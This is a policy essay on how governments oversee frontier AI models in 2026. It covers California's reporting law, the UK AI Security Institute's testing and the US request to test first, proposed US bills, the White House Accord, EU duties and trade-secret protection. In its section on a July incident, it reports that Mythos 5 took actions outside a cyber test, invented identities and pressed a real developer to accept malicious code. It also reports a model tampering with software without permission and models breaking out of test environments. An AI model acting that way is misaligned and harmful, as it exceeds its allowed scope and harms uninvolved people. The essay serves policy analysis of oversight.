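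Usage is harder to disguise than test scores. If a company moves most of its internal computing to a new model, its staff probably find that model better, even if the official results don't show it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests reporting the share of internal computing that goes to such models. It also suggests reporting test scores for each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. A jump in usage without a matching jump in scores would give officials good reason to ask questions.

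### What California already requires

In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* concluded that there was no governance of internal deployment. Five months later, California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). It covers frontier models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. The California Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The agency's web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, has a portal for submitting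 them confidentially.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and say whether an incident involved internal use. The rules require more openness about public models. A large developer that releases one must publish the results of its catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved, according to Mayer Brown (2025).

The law gives a government office regular information about internal use, but probably not enough for a security review. Kwon and Casper note that the state receives summaries without the underlying test data and has no independent way to verify them. The law doesn't define how "extensively" a company must use a model internally before certain duties apply, or which changes to a model require an update between reports. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, at least requires developers to register, so officials know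 which companies should report.

Three months is also a long time at the current pace of AI progress. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 78% between quarterly reports, compared with 21% between the monthly reports that the America First Policy Institute suggests. The California office specialises in earthquakes, fires and other emergencies, and it can't run the NSA's hacking test or judge what a foreign intelligence service would do with a stolen model.

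A federal reporting rule could build on California's with fairly little extra work, since large developers already prepare the summaries. It would need to add the test scores and usage figures, require an extra report after a large gain, and send the results to people who can tell which models are worth testing.

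## Britain's AI Security Institute and the US request to test first

Britain tests frontier models through one public body, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The institute works closely with the country's intelligence and defence agencies but has no legal power over developers, which give it access to unreleased models voluntarily. In September 2026, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. Britain had no law requiring the companies to provide access sooner.

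### A safety institute with security partners

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023, the month it hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In April 2024 the institute and its new American counterpart agreed to test models jointly and to share research, experts and access to models, according to UK AISI.

Peter Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that he had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name that February because the new name better reflected its focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government also gave the institute a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, as it announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The older concern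 about models escaping human control remained. Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025) records a ministerial statement that the danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* lists the institute's other security partners, including the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ. In June 2026 the institute's interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer. It then had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to UK AISI.

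The institute nevertheless belongs to the civilian side of government. It was part of the science department until July 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham divided that department's work among other departments and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. It is now closer to the prime minister, but it can still publish its work and deal openly with companies in a way that GCHQ could not.

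AI Now, a research institute critical of the AI industry, objected in 2025 that the AI Security Institute's partnership with the defence laboratory signalled a turn towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. The partnership alone is weak evidence of that. Axios's report that British intelligence had access to Mythos Preview through the AI Security Institute strengthens the objection, because it suggests that companies providing models for safety testing may also be giving intelligence agencies access to them.

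### What it tests and publishes

Besides weapons and hacking, the institute studies how well companies' safeguards resist misuse and whether models behave as intended. Its work on loss of control includes testing whether a model can copy itself, carry out AI research, manipulate people or evade oversight.

Companies have good reason to cooperate because they get free testing from specialists with government knowledge of attackers, and can tell customers that an outside body has examined the model. For example, the institute reported weaknesses in OpenAI's biological safeguards, the sort of help a developer would otherwise have to pay for.

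The institute measures AI hacking ability with a time horizon like METR's, but at a stricter 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, though the institute did not know whether they had started a new one.

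The institute also runs models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a range called "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, since 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But the results do show that the model can complete both attacks, which matters more to defenders than the exact rate.

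Defenders get these results partly through the National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes advice to businesses. UK AISI says tracking the pace of progress can help governments prepare.

### The July incident

Testing can cause harm. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute ran seven models through 122 attempts on two cyber ranges between 25 and 28 July 2026. The developers' filters were switched off for at least Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the institute had given the models internet access because real attackers have it. Models took 19 actions outside the exercise across ten of the runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented identities and pressed a real software developer to accept malicious code.

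Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among Mythos 5's 43, or about one in five. This is a high rate for behaviour that affected real people and organisations. The institute could have prevented much of this behaviour with tighter limits on internet access.

The institute published an account on 4 August, a week after the last run, and paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the institute made with help from the National Cyber Security Centre: stricter control of internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a review of how it designs them. By 1 October, the institute could resume most of its testing.

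US officials are not known to have cited this incident as a reason for their request. But it weakens the case that the institute urgently needed every new model in September, because for most of that month it could not have run its most dangerous hacking tests, though its other tests were still worth running.

### The request from Washington

In early September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this had never happened before with an Anthropic model. Anthropic offered the model only to a set of US organisations and said it was working with the US government to add other partners, in the US and abroad, as quickly as possible.

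On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) reports that a senior official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners got the models. The official also gave the reason "Because they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

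That last claim is hard to reconcile with events in June, when American and British testers both worked on Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Perhaps the Americans had always gone first and there had usually been time for both. The unpublished August framework may also have changed the rules for allies.

Anthropic appears to have complied with the US request, but it is less clear whether OpenAI did. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that the institute was not going to get either company's new models, but OpenAI declined to comment. On 28 September the institute published an evaluation of another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. It found that in simulations Astra tampered with software that others rely on, without permission, more often than earlier OpenAI models did (UK AISI). The evaluation doesn't settle whether OpenAI had complied, because the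 institute may have tested Astra after its release.

### Britain gets its access back

The British government avoided a public quarrel. One official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, lobbied privately.

The effort to regain access succeeded within weeks. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarises a Telegraph report of 11 October that the administration had restored the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Narayan still planned to say in a speech the next day that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves.

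The White House and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the reversal, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). No text of the request or its withdrawal is public, so outsiders can't tell whether the British now get models at the same time as American testers or only after them.

Either way, early testing has resumed. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, draws on tests of unreleased models, including a version of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, less than a month after the reported reversal.

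### Why a security agency wants to be first

A safety tester loses little when somebody else tests the same model. If the British find a jailbreak that the Americans missed, both countries are safer once the developer fixes it. If both find the same jailbreak, each can be more confident in the result.

A security agency's position is different because it partly wants a head start. Suppose the NSA uses a new model to find a flaw in a widely used router. It has to get the flaw repaired on American networks before an attacker finds it, and everyone else with the model is a possible source of leaks. If the agency wants to use the flaw for spying, it has even more reason to keep the model to itself, since an ally who finds the same flaw may have it repaired.

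The institute's close links with GCHQ make this conflict worse. A purely civilian tester could promise to use a model only for safety work. The White House knows that a model sent to the institute may reach British intelligence, so it may have to treat the transfer as sharing a capability with another state. The NSA and GCHQ have shared intelligence since the 1940s, but even close allies withhold some tools from each other.

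A developer's nationality is also an awkward basis for claiming the first test, because it can be unclear. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London but an American owner. The institute also works with other allies. It says that in mid-2026 Britain made a joint statement on AI safety with Germany and extended its partnership with Australia's institute. If each government insisted on testing first any model made on its soil or by a company it considered its own, a developer with laboratories in several countries could face incompatible demands.

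### American priority and allied testing

The best argument for letting the US test first is that someone has to, and the US government can do the most with a short lead because it is responsible for many of the networks at risk and has authority over the companies. Each additional group with access to an unfiltered model also adds some risk of misuse or theft, as July's runaway tests showed.

The risk of theft is easy to overstate, though. A tester who works through an interface never holds the model's weights. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, also told the Guardian that the AI companies themselves could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, a spy has little need to go through the institute.

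Early allied testing also helps the United States. The institute is much better funded than CAISI and may find problems that CAISI misses. British and American organisations run much of the same software, so repairing a flaw that the British find and report helps both.

The time available for such repairs is shrinking. UK AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to prepare. An ally that gets a model a month late loses between a seventh and a quarter of that time, and one that never gets the model has to rely on other people's warnings to prepare.

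Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warned in July that a trusted-partner scheme open to only some countries would increase fears of such a gap. Britain is about as well placed as any ally to join such a scheme. If even British testers could lose access without notice, governments with less to offer Washington have little reason to expect that they would keep theirs.

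Putting the British second may also exclude them in practice. If each country wanted 30 days, a company would have to delay its launch by 60 days or cut one review short. It would almost certainly cut the British review, since the institute can't delay a release and the US government has shown it can stop one.

I think letting the US test first for a short time is defensible for hacking tests, because there are networks to repair first. It makes little sense for the rest of the institute's work. The US can repair its networks without keeping British scientists from checking whether a model helps with biological weapons. A second opinion on Mythos 5.1 would have been valuable because Anthropic itself was unsure how much the model could help experts build such a weapon. The White House could have let both countries run the biological and safeguard tests at the same time and held back only the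 hacking tests for a few weeks.

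## Bills for compulsory review and the White House Accord on outside audits

No law gave British testers a right to see new AI models, so in September 2026 the White House could ask Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold theirs. American officials have no such right either. By early December, members of Congress had made three proposals to create one: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. The White House had chosen self-regulation instead. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising among other things to have outside auditors check their safety controls.

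### Two earlier bills

Five senators, including the Republican Mitt Romney and the Democrat Jack Reed, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act on 19 December 2024. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to guard against extreme risks, mainly CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that the office would have worked with industry to stop foreign adversaries from misusing frontier models. The bill's table of contents also lists oversight of certain chips and of rented computing infrastructure. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

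The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would put the Energy Department in charge of compulsory review. According to the security company ObjectSecurity, developers of models trained with a lot of computing power would have to submit them to red-teaming and standardised tests, some of them classified. They could not deploy a model without complying, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill as introduced in the Senate would also give the department 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight based on the testing programme's results. If superintelligence seems likely, the programme would have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, including "potential nationalization".

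The Energy Department was a natural choice for nuclear risks but a less obvious one for hacking, which is the NSA's field.

### From Mythos to the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to join a bill that would override state AI laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed, and wrote that Mythos Preview's hacking ability had motivated her, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Their discussion draft ran to 269 pages. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later.

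The July bill set its threshold for covered models at 10²⁶ training operations, the same as in Biden's revoked order, but counted any substantial later modification along with the original training run, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. This would cover some of the improvements developers make after initial training, but not gains from extra computing power when a model is used.

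Supporters quoted in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* liked that the bill tied its duties to large spending on AI research, which spared smaller companies, and that it replaced a patchwork of state rules. Others objected to overriding the states. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also criticized the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill relied heavily on a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who had 180 days to write the rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill created this post in a single line of its definitions.

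Trahan has since revised the bill so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

### The three proposals of December 2026

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three proposals would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in who does the testing and what a company must do before a launch.

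| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
| Stage | Discussion draft, 2 December | Introduced 3 December | Revision of the July bill |
| Models covered | Frontier models, including those used only internally | Advanced models awaiting release | In the July version, those above 10²⁶ operations |
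| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Power over release | The Commerce Secretary can block a model | No release without approval | The government can block dangerous models |
| Federal safety standards | Binding | Not described | None binding |

**Licensing or blocking.** Under MONITOR, a company needs permission to launch a model, while under FRONTIER it can launch unless officials object. The difference matters most if the new office is too small for its work, which is likely if it starts from something as small as CAISI. An overworked licensing office delays every model, including harmless ones, while an overworked office that can only object lets dangerous models through. SAFE could also cause delays, because government staff would have to test each model before anyone used it.

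**Security agencies.** Hashim and colleagues mention no separate role for the NSA or NNSA in any of the three proposals. SAFE could most easily include one, since its evaluators would work for the government and some could hold security clearances. The private organisations testing models under MONITOR and FRONTIER could test for biological risks fairly well, but without access to Restricted Data, their nuclear weapons testing would have the same limits as OpenAI's testing of o1.

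A separate text from the House Science Committee would establish in law a Center for AI Security and Innovation, also in the Commerce Department, within 60 days of enactment. It defines "intelligence community", presumably so that those agencies can have some part in the work.

In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors of SAFE promise "due process", but neither that announcement nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison mentions rules for protecting trade secrets or classified test material. SAFE needs such rules most, because evaluators who work inside a company will see much more than the model they are testing.

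**General ability.** SAFE goes further than any earlier American proposal in treating fast AI progress as a danger in itself. Under the bill, CAISI could require companies to set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or to limit the inputs to AI development, such as computing power. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

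A limit on the growth of capabilities would have the same measurement problems as a trigger based on general ability. Computing power would be much easier to check, but a limit on it would miss gains from better training methods.

SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This liability could cover incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, and it would give companies a reason to be careful with internal models even when no evaluator is watching.

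**Start date.** Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will double five times in that period. The horizons of the best public models would grow from 27 hours to 864, about five months of full-time human work. Even at the slower pace METR estimated in January, horizons would grow nearly sevenfold. The evaluators would therefore test models very different from those that prompted the bill. Hashim and colleagues give no start date for MONITOR.

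None of this will happen soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills in the next one. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control that Congress, but Trump could veto any bill it passes.

### How dangerous must a model be?

The scope of a power to block AI models depends on the evidence it requires. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, Politico obtained a draft that Anthropic was showing lawmakers, which set a much more specific condition for blocking a model.

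Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the draft bill, under which the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically test companies and their models. The companies could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results.

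The condition fits hacking better than biology. A working attack on a power grid could be hours away from use, but a novice with a model's help would probably need months of laboratory work to make a pathogen. That danger could be foreseeable and serious long before it was imminent. The list omits chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons.

Warnings could also come late. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. An evaluator who discovered the danger on the second day of a four-week test would therefore have no duty to report it for nearly a month.

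Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that other safety advocates were angry too, and that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

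Anthropic has a commercial interest in a high bar, but the June export controls also gave it a fair reason to want one. The jailbreak that Amazon found would probably not have met the draft's condition, since many weaker models could produce the same results. But a bar that prevents another such recall might also prevent a justified one, if officials have good evidence of danger but can't show that harm is imminent.

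SAFE deals with this through two powers. Jacobs describes the first, an emergency authority, as applying when a model poses "a serious and immediate danger", which resembles Anthropic's wording. The second would let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous when evaluators tested it before release. This arrangement is better because officials need strong grounds to take away a tool that people already use, while briefly delaying an unreleased model does less harm.

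### The White House Accord

Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord at the White House. It consists of one page of text and a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover risks from hacking, biology and chemistry, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
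2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

The first layer covers unreleased models, which Executive Order 14409 covers only if the company asks for a review. The first layer also covers biological and chemical risks, which the order's hacking threshold does not. The accord does not mention nuclear weapons.

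The accord's design resembles the way large companies audit their accounts, with internal controls, an internal audit team, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. That system works partly because accountants have detailed standards to check against. After the Enron scandal, Congress also created a body to inspect the auditors, because companies choose and pay the firms that check them. The accord has no such inspector, and comparable standards for AI don't exist yet.

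The deadlines make the second problem worse. The White House's task force on AI told companies to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Hashim and colleagues report. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Companies have to choose auditors a month before they know the minimum controls those auditors should expect. An auditor can use the time to learn how a company works, but any verdict before February will be based largely on the company's own rules.

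Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Mascellino's account mentions no penalty for a company that hires a friendly auditor or ignores a bad report. The reports go to the company's board, and the account mentions no requirement to share them with the government. If an auditor found that a model could help make a nerve agent, the directors would hear about it, but government officials might not.

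The task force's chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's release *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Clayton can therefore press companies to meet the deadlines, even though the accord gives the intelligence agencies no right to test a model. The release describes a letter in which Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged Clayton and the president's science adviser to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety and to cyber threats from AI.

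The accord leaves government the work auditors can't do: testing with classified information, judging what a foreign intelligence service would gain from a model, and stopping a release. It doesn't settle whether the promises should become law, though it says that may eventually make sense.

### What Europe already requires

Most of the accord's signatories already face legal duties in Europe. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets that condition or the developer learns that it will.

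The developer then has to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, reduce any systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025, offers companies one way to show that they comply. It names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- CBRN weapons
- loss of control over a model
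- hacking
- harmful manipulation of people

For each model, signatories normally send the EU AI Office a report describing the results and their safeguards by the time the model goes on the market. They must also report incidents, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, and ten for a death. California allows 15 days for most incidents.

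The AI Office is a civilian part of the Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and ultimately order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code. Companies don't need approval before launching a model, so the Act is closer to FRONTIER than to MONITOR.

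A civilian office in Europe already has a legal right to see CBRN assessments of American models, while the US government still relies on the companies' consent. An American reporting rule would add little burden, since the companies could send much the same documents to the US government.

The European system has weaknesses that an American one could avoid. National security remains the responsibility of the EU's member states, so the AI Office has no intelligence service or weapons laboratory. It can check whether a company followed a sensible method for assessing nuclear risk, but an American company can't lawfully send it Restricted Data to show that its conclusion is right. The Act also deals mainly with models that companies place on the European market, and a model kept for internal research can fall outside it.

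Meta refused to sign the EU's AI code of practice in 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty, but signed the White House Accord a year later. The AI Act still applies to Meta even though it did not sign the code, whereas a company that does not sign the accord has no duties under it.

The measures differ most clearly in how they would treat a model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, has no unusual hacking ability, and has not been released outside its developer. SAFE's evaluators would test it before the company's staff used it. MONITOR's approval rule would not apply until the company wanted to release it, and the European rules might not apply either. Under the accord, the developer should notice the danger and tell its board. Executive Order 14409 would not cover the model.

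### The case for compulsion

Jacobs argues that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and attack other companies' systems. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn’t be the exception," she said when she released the outline of SAFE. Maloy, her Republican co-sponsor, argues more mildly that companies should show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, and that outsiders should check the work.

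In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argues from the example of social media, where he says Congress failed by letting companies regulate themselves. He likes the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but thinks only a law can make every company accept them.

The accord's list of signatories supports his view. It doesn't include Microsoft or Amazon, both of which develop models, or the secretive Safe Superintelligence. A company that expects a bad audit can decline to sign, or sign and choose an undemanding auditor, so voluntary schemes give officials the most information about companies that were already willing to talk to them.

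Not all of the companies oppose legal duties. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

### The case against it

Trump wants companies to police themselves and has promised not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to outdo the Industrial Revolution. David Sacks, who advises him on AI, presented the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. A voluntary scheme is faster, which is a reason to start with the accord, but not to forgo legislation. The companies had about three months from signing to hire auditors, while most of SAFE would not apply until the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed it in January.

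A more practical objection is that nobody yet knows how to do what a law would demand. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules in 2026, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the blueprint's main requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, depend on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". If Congress made such tests compulsory now, companies might spend their effort on passing bad tests, and a pass could give false reassurance.

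The lack of reliable testing methods is a serious problem for any law that makes a release depend on a test score. Private auditors need the same methods, so this problem is no reason to prefer the accord. It is also a weaker objection to requiring developers to give officials access to their models and existing test results, which would help officials develop better tests. Congress could begin with that requirement and add passing scores in fields where the tests prove reliable.

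Opponents of licensing also have reason to fear political abuse. All three proposals would give the new powers to the Commerce Department, which imposed the June export controls on Anthropic. A president could use MONITOR's approval rule to reward friendly companies and delay others, with the delays looking like ordinary caution.

Hashim and colleagues observe that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the administration already does. A law could improve on current practice by requiring officials to give reasons, meet deadlines and defend their decisions in court, but only if it also limited the older powers. If Congress created a licensing office and left export controls as they are, a company could win approval from one part of the Commerce Department and receive a letter from another ordering it to stop.

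## Trade secrets and the government's conflicting roles

Officials who review a frontier model may see information that would be worth billions of dollars to a competitor. The company has to trust them not to leak it and to use it only for the review. American law deals with leaks fairly well but does much less to stop officials from using the information for other purposes. That is a concern because the same government buys AI models, uses them for hacking, and is fighting one of their developers in court.

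### What a reviewer may ask for

The table runs from the least sensitive kind of access to the most sensitive.

| Access | What it adds to a test | What a leak would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | What a customer could get from the model | Little after release; before it, rivals learn what is coming |
| A version with fewer safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past its refusals | Outsiders could misuse it until the company cut them off |
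| The model's raw written reasoning | Whether it suspected a test or planned to deceive | Rivals could train their own models on it |
| Training data, methods and computing power | Whether training rewarded bad behaviour, or included the test questions | Rivals could copy the methods |
| The weights | How the model works inside, and what it can do after retraining | Anyone could run it for good, without safeguards |

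Leaks generally get harder to undo further down the table. METR (2026) reports that in March attackers stole one of its API keys, a kind of password that lets software use a model, and ran up a large bill on public models. A company can cancel a stolen key in minutes, but if this one had given access to a version without safeguards, the thieves could have used that version until somebody noticed. If a rival learns a training method, the company has no way to undo the leak.

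A model's raw reasoning is sensitive because it can be used for distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that distillation transfers a model's abilities but not its safeguards (Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Reasoning is probably better training material than finished answers because it includes the steps.

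Companies and security agencies may disagree about whether training methods or model weights are the more important secret. A company may worry more about its training methods, because a rival could apply a good one to every future model, whereas the weights of today's best model will be outdated within a year or so. An intelligence agency is likely to worry more about the weights, because a thief would immediately have a working hacking tool. A review could therefore guard the weights very well and still leave the company worried about its training methods.

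Reviewers can avoid some of this conflict by asking only for what they need to answer their question. To learn whether a model can break into a network, they need a version without safeguards but not the training data. They need training records and the model's raw reasoning to learn whether training accidentally rewarded deception. They need the weights mainly if they want to retrain the model as a thief might, or if their questions are too secret to send to the company's servers.

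Testers also have secrets, because their questions reveal what they fear. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, asked AI companies whether they kept records of outside testers' exchanges with unreleased models. One reply was that the company would ask the evaluators for permission. Another was that it could avoid keeping records on request, "if technically feasible". That might satisfy a private evaluator but not an agency whose questions are classified.

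### What American law protects

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. Offenders face a fine or up to a year in prison, and must be dismissed. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that companies can't sue under the Act, but they can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing their secrets unlawfully.

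The Freedom of Information Act exempts from disclosure trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government has obtained from a company. Since *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a company has not had to show that release would cause it substantial competitive harm. Information qualifies as confidential if the company keeps it private and gave it to the government under a promise of privacy. A separate exemption covers properly classified information.

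These exemptions suit material a company hands over better than test results. If the NSA discovers a weakness in a model, the agency produced that finding itself and arguably did not obtain it from the company. Officials might be able to classify the finding. They could also test the model under a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract between a federal laboratory and a company. The laboratory can then withhold results for up to five years if they would have counted as trade secrets had the company supplied them. It isn't public whether CAISI's agreements with developers offer this protection.

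Companies seem unsure when sensitive information they voluntarily give agencies could become public. Meserole asked for clear guidance on this in June.

Whether a company gets compensation can also depend on a written promise of confidentiality. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto, a pesticide maker, objected to the Environmental Protection Agency disclosing the company's test data and using it to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government might owe compensation for data submitted under an explicit legal guarantee of confidentiality. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted without that guarantee. The exact confidentiality terms under Executive Order 14409 therefore matter to AI companies, but the White House has not published them.

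### Where the protection runs out

The Trade Secrets Act restricts the disclosure of a company's information but not its use. Agencies can usually share this information with one another for official purposes. An agency that learned from a model a better way to find software flaws could apply it without disclosing anything. The Freedom of Information Act does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress.

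Some of the government's best testers probably fall outside the Trade Secrets Act, which applies mainly to federal employees. Contractors run the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories and employ nearly all the scientists there. Nondisclosure agreements can bind those scientists, and other laws punish the theft of trade secrets, but a careless remark is unlikely to count as theft.

Trade secrets are especially hard to protect when staff leave for a rival. Taking documents can be a crime, but an evaluator who only remembers that an expensive experiment failed could still save a new employer months of work, and the company that ran the experiment would struggle to prove it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods in its rules for outside assessors. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, does not enforce most agreements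 that keep people from taking a job, so companies may be unable to rely on cooling-off periods there. Long cooling-off periods would also make it harder for CAISI to recruit, since many of the people who can test frontier models come from AI companies and may want to go back.

Government secrecy can keep a company from learning what officials found in its own model. NNSA faced this problem when it tested Claude. Officials may explain a classified finding only to people who have a clearance and a need to know. The engineers who would have to fix the model usually have no clearance, and those who aren't US citizens generally can't get one.

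### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

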